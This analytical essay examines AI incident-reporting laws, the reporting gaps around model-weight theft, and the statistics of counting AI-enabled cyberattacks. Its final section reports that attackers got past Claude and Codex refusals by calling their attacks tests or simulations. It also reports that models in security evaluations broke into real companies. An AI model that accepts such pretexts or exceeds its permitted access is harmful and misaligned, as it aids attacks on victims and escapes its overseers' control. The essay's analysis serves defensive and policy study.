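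The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it classifies as having "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice explains in more detail how they can comply. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, and those reports go to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them.

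The fourth law in the table, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), isn't specific to AI. The US Congress passed it in 2022 to make organisations in sectors such as energy, health and information technology report serious attacks to CISA. The duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026. The table's entries on who must report and what counts as an incident follow the rule CISA proposed in 2024.

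| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code of practice (EU) | CIRCIA (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Larger organisations in critical infrastructure, and some smaller ones |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments |
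| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | CISA |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment |
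| What becomes public | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | Annual report from 2028 | Nothing required | Anonymised quarterly findings |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No report | Probably no report | Report within 5 days under the code; unclear under the Act alone | Probably a report, if the developer is covered |

### A theft of weights in which nobody is hurt

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model and disappears. Nobody is injured, and the developer discovers the theft a week later.

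SB 53 wouldn't require a report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists unauthorised access to weights and their removal as critical safety incidents, but only if the result is "death or bodily injury", however valuable the weights are. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in property damage, but the model itself must have done something, such as carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. A person copying a file doesn't meet that test, and a fall in the developer's share value wouldn't count as property damage.

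The duty to report could still arise later. If the thief used the model six months later to help injure someone, the theft would have resulted in injury, and the developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovering the connection. By then the report would be of little use for recovering the weights or warning other developers. The developer might also never find out that the stolen model was involved.

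New York's law appears to have the same gap. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists death or injury as a condition for incidents involving access to weights. This is a weak source for a point of law, but it fits with the lawyers' accounts of how closely the amended Act follows California's. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader and included theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. The amendments made the two states' laws more consistent but removed what would have been the most useful US reporting duty for anyone studying model theft.

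The EU Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer whose model weights were copied could argue that none of these occurred, since it still has the original. An official could reply that losing control of an asset worth billions is serious harm to property. The code of practice avoids this argument by listing the exfiltration of model weights among serious cybersecurity breaches, with a first report due within five days. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta refused, so whether it must report copied weights depends on the Act's definition.

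CIRCIA would probably cover the theft if the final rule resembles the 2024 proposal, which counts a substantial loss of confidentiality in an organisation's systems as a reportable incident, even without an injury. The developer would also have to count as part of critical infrastructure, which is likely for a large technology company but less certain for a small AI laboratory.

Even where a developer had to report the theft, CISA and the EU's AI Office could both know about it without it appearing in any public database. The public is more likely to find out from a securities filing. In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The rule doesn't cover private companies, and a very large company might decide that the loss of one model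 isn't material.

California's first annual report may therefore contain few or no incidents. That would mostly reflect the narrow definition and would not show that developers had lost no weights.

### Publication and confidentiality

The best argument for publication is that people other than the victim need the information. When criminals broke into Blackbaud, its clients had to know about the breach before they could protect the people whose data they had stored there. Publication also lets outsiders check a company's account of an incident. Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, so outside researchers could compare the two companies' accounts. If Hugging Face had reported only to a government office, OpenAI could have controlled much more easily how the public learned about the attack.

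Supporters of confidentiality reply that companies will report less if each report can lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity. A detailed account can also help the next attacker, particularly if other companies have the same weakness. Many participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues describe wanted more openness about AI systems but opposed publishing every flaw. These objections are strong for technical details and for the first days after an attack, but weaker for the fact that an attack took place, especially once the company has fixed the problem.

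Aviation combines the two approaches. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report mistakes and near misses. Its staff remove identifying details and put many of the reports in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, generally doesn't penalise someone for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days. Pilots can trust the system more easily because NASA has no power to punish them. The system excludes accidents and crimes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately and publishes its findings, including the name of the airline.

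An AI version could treat a failed attempt to copy weights as a near miss and a successful theft as an accident. Developers would report failed attempts in confidence to a body that couldn't fine them. After a successful theft, an independent investigator would publish the basic facts, such as the date, the kind of model, how the thief got in and how the developer found out. This seems better than California's approach, which keeps individual reports secret and doesn't cover most thefts.

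In aviation, removing a name from an incident report usually protects the person who made it, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if a report said "one developer lost the weights of its newest model," journalists might identify the company within a day. In such cases, a promise of anonymity would be misleading, and legal protection for companies that report promptly would be more useful.

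The other difference from accidents is that a theft involves an opponent who can react to what investigators publish. A spy agency that learns its theft has been noticed may destroy evidence or switch to another route. A fixed delay before publication would reduce this problem. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and a similar period would let a developer close the thief's way in and warn its competitors. If investigators needed longer, they could ask a court or an independent official, who would decide on each extension separately. Without these reviews, a temporary delay could easily turn into permanent secrecy, and databases would go on listing no thefts of frontier weights long after several governments knew of one.

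## What the records can show about trends

*AI Hacking Incidents* lists five AI-enabled attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Such attacks are probably becoming more common, but the figures can't establish this because the site's editors count published reports, as they warn on its front page. The number of reports can rise while the number of attacks stays the same.

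The conclusion follows from the counts only if five conditions held from 2023 to 2026.

| Condition | Did it hold? | Effect on the apparent rise |
|---|---|---|
| The definition stayed the same | In wording, probably; the mix of attacks changed | Unclear |
| Investigators were equally able to detect attackers' use of AI | No | Exaggerates it |
| People who knew of an attack were equally likely to publish it | Almost certainly not | Exaggerates it |
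| The editors searched equally hard for every year | Partly | Probably exaggerates it |
| The latest months are complete | No | Understates it |

Miessler built the site over a few weeks in autumn 2026, so the wording of the definition had little time to change. But the definition covers very different events. Judging by their titles, all five entries for 2023 and ten of the 27 for 2024 involve deepfakes, face swaps or cloned voices. Two more for 2024 are about thieves who ran AI models on other people's cloud accounts, which some compilers would list as stolen access. The increase from five entries to 177 therefore combines growth in older kinds of attack with the arrival of new ones. Weaker evidence doesn't explain the increase, because the share of attacks graded as confirmed is about the same for 2023 and 2024 (15 of 32) as for 2025 and 2026 (131 of 257).

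Detection has improved mainly because AI companies began to look for misuse and publish what they found. Five of the 27 attacks for 2024 come from OpenAI and Microsoft's February announcement, and an October report by OpenAI seems to account for three more. Without those two publications, the count for 2024 might have been 19. Google and Anthropic started publishing cases in 2025, so part of that year's increase comes from two more companies reporting. Yearly totals also depend partly on when companies publish, since the site dates all five attacks from the February announcement to that month, although Microsoft had been tracking the groups before then.

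Interest in AI-enabled attacks has grown too, and this can directly raise the count in the OECD's monitor (AIM). OECD's *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* (2026) is an entry about a trend. It reports that AI systems had doubled the discovery of software flaws compared with 2025, and cites the Hugging Face break-in, which already had its own entries. A chart of AIM's monthly totals would count this entry as another event, so articles claiming that attacks are rising can increase the totals. *AI Hacking Incidents* is less affected because each of its entries is supposed to describe one operation.

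Search effort is harder to judge. The same people searched for attacks from all four years at about the same time, which is fairer than comparing a small team's work in 2023 with a large team's in 2026. But recent reports are easier to find, since old web pages disappear and search engines tend to favour new ones. The editors now aim to refresh the site daily, so they will catch attacks in 2027 that they would have missed in 2023, which will make next year's comparison less fair than this one.

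The missing months have the opposite effect, because they lower the count for 2026. The 177 attacks cover 321 days, and at the same pace the full year would have about 201. Even that is probably too low, because some attacks take months to become public. Miessler's count for 2026 was still changing when he wrote about it. His newsletter of 18 November gives 286 attacks in total, three fewer than the site, and all three missing attacks are from 2026.

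### Three factors in every count

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes three things, which can be written as a formula:

recorded count = exposure × attacks per exposure × reporting probability

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a given kind of attack could have happened. Depending on the question, researchers could measure it by the number of companies criminals can reach or the number of people with access to a capable model. Reporting probability is the chance that the compilation includes an attack that happened.

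The table uses invented numbers. The count doubles from 10 to 20 in all four versions of the second year.

| | Companies exposed | Attacks per 100 companies | Attacks | Reporting probability | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10,000 | 2 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Second year, better reporting | 10,000 | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Second year, more companies | 20,000 | 2 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Second year, more attacks per company | 10,000 | 4 | 400 | 5% | 20 |
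| Second year, fewer attacks per company | 20,000 | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 |

With better reporting alone, the number of attacks and the attack rate are unchanged. With more companies, there are twice as many attacks but the rate is still flat, so attacks are rising even though each company is in no more danger than before. In the last row, the danger to each company has halved. Someone who sees only the records can't tell these situations apart.

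The 2026 count on *AI Hacking Incidents*, scaled up to a full year, is about seven and a half times the 2024 count. Better reporting could explain the whole increase only if fewer than about 14% of attacks reached the site in 2024, since at most 100% can reach it now. A figure well below 14% is quite plausible. If only 2% of attacks reached the site in 2024, a rise to 15% would explain the whole increase.

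Exposure has certainly grown. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures for ChatGPT's weekly users of 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. Averaging the start and end of each year gives 220 million users for 2024 and 575 million for 2025, an increase of 2.6 times. The site's count roughly tripled between those years, from 27 to 80, so recorded attacks per ChatGPT user hardly changed. The comparison is crude because very few users are criminals and many attackers use other models. Still, the recorded rise could have happened because many more people had access to AI, even if they were about as likely to attack with it as before.

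### Does AI do more of the work?

The site's figures also support the claim that AI now carries out more of each attack. In the attacks where the site says "AI did attack work", the AI was at least semi-autonomous.

| Year | AI assisted a human | AI did attack work | Share in which AI did attack work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 67 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 98 | 79 | 45% |

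A share is more reliable than a count when something makes all attacks equally more likely to appear on the site, such as longer searches or more journalists covering AI. Both groups then grow by the same proportion, so the share doesn't change. The share is also unaffected by how much of each year the records cover.

Biases that affect one group more than the other distort AI's share of the listed attacks. Suppose there are 100 attacks a year and AI does the work in 20 of them. If every attack has a 10% chance of being listed on the site, the site will list about 10, and two of those, or 20%, will be AI attacks. Now suppose that AI attacks become news and their chance of being listed rises to 40%, while the chance for the others stays at 10%. The site will list eight of each, so AI's share will be 50% even though attackers have changed nothing.

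Any rise in the share of recorded attacks carried out by AI agents is probably due in part to how incidents are reported and labelled. An agent that breaks into companies by itself is more newsworthy than a chatbot that corrects a phishing message. Agents also keep detailed logs, so researchers who find a criminal's exposed server can see how much of the work the AI did. A criminal who pastes a chatbot's answer into his own script leaves much less evidence. Editors might also mark a 2024 attack as "assisted" only because nobody recorded which steps the AI carried out. And if newspapers have stopped reporting ordinary deepfake scams, the datasets will include fewer "assisted" cases, which will raise the agents' share.

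But the bias would have to be large to explain the whole change. For 2025, the site lists about 19 attacks in which AI did attack work for every 100 "assisted" attacks. For 2026, it lists about 81. If the true mix had stayed the same, attacks in which AI did attack work would have had to become about four times as likely to reach the site, relative to "assisted" attacks, in a single year. Chance is also unlikely to explain why the site lists no such attacks for 2024. If AI had done attack work in 20% of that year's attacks, and all attacks were equally likely to be reported, a list of 27 would include none of them about once in 400 times.

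The release dates of the tools involved also give a reason to expect the change, independent of incident reports. Claude Code and the current version of Codex, which were used in several of the best-documented cases, came out in 2025, so nobody could have used them in an attack in 2024. The claim that AI does more of the attack work is therefore better supported than the claim about the number of attacks. The exact shares are much less certain, and 45% is not an estimate of how often AI does the attack work across all AI-enabled attacks.

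### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for studying trends despite these problems. An analyst starts with a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The question takes the form "Among [these subjects] that [have this exposure], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" Doctors use a similar template to turn a vague clinical question into one whose answer they can look up.

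The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure for two periods, using separate evidence for each. Direct measurements from an authoritative source are best. Without them, the analyst combines several partial sources, and if that fails, asks experts for a plausible range. Incident databases usually provide only a minimum estimate of the harm. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst calls the question unclassifiable.

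If the estimates of harm and exposure are both good enough, the analyst compares how fast each is growing. If harm is growing faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure is rising. The analyst combines this trend with the trend in exposure to identify one of four trajectories.

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
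| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Measures for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Keep the current approach |

The paper's clearest example is self-driving cars in the United States, where companies must report crashes. Crashes involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles. The paper classifies the trajectory as "mitigating", although the number of crashes nearly doubled.

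To account for uncertainty, the analyst also gives each estimate a factor. A factor of two on an estimate of 100 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 50 and 200. Software then draws many random values from these ranges and records how often each trajectory comes up. For the cars, "mitigating" came up 91% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues describe the factors as rough estimates, so the 91% is best read as "fairly confident".

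Comparing two periods cancels out a stable bias. If a database records 5% of cases in both years, its totals are far too low but their ratio is right. This helps with car crashes, where the rules for reporting stayed much the same, but much less with AI-enabled attacks, because the probability that they are reported has probably changed a lot. The comparison also misses changes within a period, so a sharp rise followed by an equally sharp fall could look like no change.

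### AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms

In an appendix, Mengesha and colleagues apply the method to cyberattacks. They ask how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees, among those hit by AI-assisted attacks, suffer a data breach as a result each year. They compare the 12 months to October 2024 with the 12 months to October 2025, to match the periods covered by Verizon's annual breach reports.

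The incident databases had too few matching records to be of much use. The AI Incident Database had one for the first period and two for the second, and AIM had three and four. Verizon's reports had far more cases.

| Breaches in finance and insurance | To October 2024 | To October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 927 | 1,300 |
| Firms with 1,000 or more employees | 117 | 50 |
| Firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |

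Breaches at large firms fell by 57%, while those in the sector as a whole rose by 40%. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations sent Verizon their data. Their caution is reasonable because the size of some firms is unknown. If 27% of those firms had been large in both periods, the number of breaches at large firms would not have changed. That share is plausible, since large firms accounted for 42% of the breaches at firms of known size in the first period and 12% in the second.

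None of Verizon's figures separate attacks that involved AI, so Mengesha and colleagues count any use of AI by an attacker and assume that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve some. Under this assumption, the figures show the trend in breaches generally, not the effect of AI. The assumption is also weaker for the first period than for the second, since they note that little concrete evidence of attackers using generative AI existed before early 2024. If the share of breaches involving AI had risen from 30% to 90%, AI-enabled breaches would have tripled without any increase in breaches overall.

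Exposure was even harder to estimate. It should include every AI-enabled attack on these firms, including failed and unnoticed ones, and no source comes close to covering them all. The team estimated that 1,500 to 2,500 such firms exist worldwide, but that figure is little help in estimating how often criminals attack them.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore abstained from a classification. They think AI-enabled attacks on these firms probably increased, but they couldn't estimate either trend well enough to say whether an attack had become more likely to succeed. Abstaining was right, and more useful than a weak classification, because they could identify which data were missing. They suggest that the authorities that financial firms must report breaches to may have enough data to answer the question.

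They also abstained on investment scams that use deepfakes. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody counts how many people scammers approached. The AI Incident Database had 21 matching records for 2025, and a language model estimated that between 23 and 970,166 people were harmed in them.

### Using two lists to estimate what both missed

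Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their registers. Researchers could in principle use it to estimate how many incidents two compilations both missed.

Suppose list A has 60 incidents, list B has 50, and 20 are on both. List B therefore includes a third of the incidents on list A. If it also includes a third of all the incidents that happened, its 50 incidents imply a total of 150. The general formula is:

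estimated total = (size of A × size of B) ÷ number on both

The two lists contain 90 different incidents between them, so about 60 are missing from both.

The calculation works only if being on list A doesn't make an incident more likely to be on list B. Compilations that rely on the same news stories don't meet this condition, and the more sources they share, the more complete they appear. Suppose there were 150 incidents, but the editors of both lists read the same newspapers, so 40 incidents are on both. The formula then gives 60 × 50 ÷ 40, or 75. The lists contain 70 different incidents, so only five seem to be missing, when the true number is 80.

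Most pairs of public compilations have this problem. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and AIM probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. MIT's tracker uses only the AI Incident Database's reports, so comparing the two would suggest that nothing was missing. *AI Hacking Incidents* relies solely on another incident database for 31 of its attacks, which would have to be removed before comparing the two.

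Missed matches push the estimate the other way. If an analyst overlooked five of the 20 shared incidents in the first example, the estimated total would rise from 150 to 200. Matches are easy to miss because security companies use different names for the same groups and malware. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes LAMEHUG, malware used by a Russian group called FANCY BEAR. Other researchers call the group APT28 and the malware PROMPTSTEAL, so an analyst could count the same campaign twice.

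A better pair of lists would come from organisations that learn about attacks in different ways, such as an insurer that receives claims and an AI company that logs misuse. Even then, the method can't estimate the number of attacks that neither could have seen, such as a theft from an uninsured company by someone who ran an open model on his own computer.

### CrowdStrike's 89%

CrowdStrike reports that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. The phrase describes the groups rather than their individual attacks, so a group that used AI in one attack and ordinary methods in the next 50 would presumably add all 51 to the count.

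The wording changed as the figure spread. The subheading of the press release by CrowdStrike (2026) is "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", which readers will take to mean attacks that involved AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* opens by saying that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled, and only then gives the original wording. The press release also changed another figure. According to the report, the number of vulnerabilities exploited before they were disclosed rose by 42%, but the press release says that 42% of all vulnerabilities were exploited before disclosure.

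CrowdStrike appears to have counted every attack by these groups, whether or not it involved AI. One of the report's charts shows the growth in incidents for four groups that use AI, including a 134% increase for PUNK SPIDER, a ransomware group that ran AI-generated scripts during some attacks. Elsewhere in the report, CrowdStrike says that it observed 198 intrusions by PUNK SPIDER in 2025, also an increase of 134%. The two percentages would be unlikely to match if one covered only intrusions that involved AI. Treating all of these groups' attacks as AI-enabled is the same mistake that undermined MIT Sloan's claim about ransomware, although here the mistake is in the headline rather than in the report's own wording.

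The base of the 89% increase is also unclear. Neither the report's chapter on AI nor the press release gives the number of attacks in either year or a full list of the groups. The list matters because groups took up AI at different times. If ten groups used AI in 2024 and 20 in 2025, and each made 50 attacks a year throughout, counting the attacks by each year's AI users would give 500 and then 1,000, an increase of 100%, while counting the same 20 groups in both years would give no increase. CrowdStrike says that most groups that adopted AI attacked more than they had in 2024, which suggests that it compared the same groups, but it doesn't say so outright.

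Even with the same groups in both years, the figure may be too high. CrowdStrike's investigators had 198 chances to find an AI-generated script in PUNK SPIDER's intrusions, far more than they would have had with a group that attacked five times. Busy groups are therefore more likely to be labelled as AI users, and a group that was busy in 2025 is more likely to have increased its attacks since 2024. CrowdStrike may also have had more customers in 2025, and so seen more of every group's attacks.

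To tell whether AI made the difference, one would need to know how much more active groups without AI became over the same period. CrowdStrike itself concludes that AI mainly improves established methods, and that LAMEHUG was not meaningfully more effective than ordinary malware. The 89% figure is reasonable evidence that the groups it knows to use AI were more active in 2025, but it doesn't measure how fast AI-enabled attacks are growing.

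### What Verizon's breach reports can say

Verizon's reports cover many more cases. According to Mengesha and colleagues' summary, the 2025 edition analysed 22,052 security incidents, including 12,195 confirmed breaches. The 2026 edition, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, analysed more than 31,000 incidents and more than 22,000 breaches. Verizon counts an event as an incident if it compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and as a breach only if an unauthorised person obtained data.

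Verizon's count of breaches rose by about 80% and its count of incidents by about 41%. But the records come from Verizon's own investigators, police, forensic firms, insurers and information-sharing groups, and the set of contributors changes each year. If ten contributors supply 1,000 breaches in each year and two new ones add 800 in the second, the total rises by 80% although nothing has changed for the original ten. The share of incidents that were breaches also rose, from 55% to about 71%. Attackers may have succeeded more often, or some new contributors may investigate only breaches. Verizon could reduce this uncertainty by also publishing totals for only the contributors that took part in both years.

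For AI, the 2026 edition relies on separate data from Anthropic about 793 "threat actors" who broke its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median actor asked Claude for help with about 15 different attack techniques, and a few asked about 40 or 50. Like Anthropic's own study of 832 banned accounts, the data shows what people wanted from the model but not how many of them attacked anyone. The two studies cover almost the same months, so the 793 actors probably overlap heavily with those accounts and aren't independent evidence.

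Verizon receives anonymised incident records, which makes it hard to connect a user's prompts to a particular victim. Verizon's report can therefore describe how attackers got in and which industries they hit, but not the share of breaches that involved AI. Its contributors could report more, since insurers can calculate claim rates and Anthropic has the prompts. The report concludes that AI mostly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know.

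### What single cases can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that something is possible, and for a security team to take it seriously. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* reports that Snorre Fagerland, who found the exposed copies of the program Cairn, had assumed that hackers' AI agents needed at least some supervision. He changed his mind after watching agents that apparently ran on a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code break into one company after another.

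Details of a case can also correct assumptions about what an attack requires. According to Satter, the agent that helped the ransomware gang Aur0ra ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more basic model than the ones whose hacking skills have worried officials in Washington. Restrictions on only the newest models would not have stopped the gang.

Comparing cases can reveal a common method. GTG-1002's operators, Aur0ra's hackers and the apparent beginner who breached 14 companies all told the AI that their attacks were a test or simulation. SlashGear reports that Claude refused nine of the beginner's requests and Codex refused one, but that he used this story to get past the refusals. Developers can use these cases to improve their safeguards, but not to work out how often the story succeeds, because the people it failed for left no stolen data to be found.

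A single case may include a success rate. The busiest user of Cairn succeeded at roughly 8% of the sites his agents attacked, at a cost of $50 per success, or about $4 per attempt. These figures apply to one person's agents and the online shops he chose. The success rate might range from zero at a bank with a good security team to more than half at neglected websites.

A single case can badly distort a trend if compilers change how they count. If *AI Hacking Incidents* counted each of the 100 sites compromised through Cairn separately, this one campaign would have more than three times as many entries as all of 2024.

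A lack of cases is evidence only if someone would probably have noticed and reported one. If each event independently has a probability r of being reported, the chance that n events all go unreported is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is 90%, two events would both go unreported only 1% of the time, so an empty record is good evidence that there weren't two. When r is 5%, ten events would all go unreported 60% of the time. For a spy agency's theft of a frontier model's weights, r is probably closer to 5%. If an attack left a large city without power for days, r would be closer to 90% for the power cut itself, though investigators might take much longer to discover that AI had played a part.

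A lack of cases is most informative when the number of opportunities is known, the logs are complete and someone has deliberately searched them. Anthropic's review of its security evaluations comes close to meeting these conditions. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Claude could have obtained internet access in all 141,006 runs, and that the three break-ins involved six of them. If that is accurate, about one run in 23,500 was involved in a break-in, and the absence of incidents in the rest is informative, provided the search would have recognised them.

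Irregular, which ran tests for several AI developers, published its own account on 14 August but did not say how many times a model had attacked a real system. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of ambiguous wording that made several break-ins sound like one. Until Irregular publishes that total and the number of runs it searched, the lack of further public cases from its tests is very weak evidence that no others occurred.
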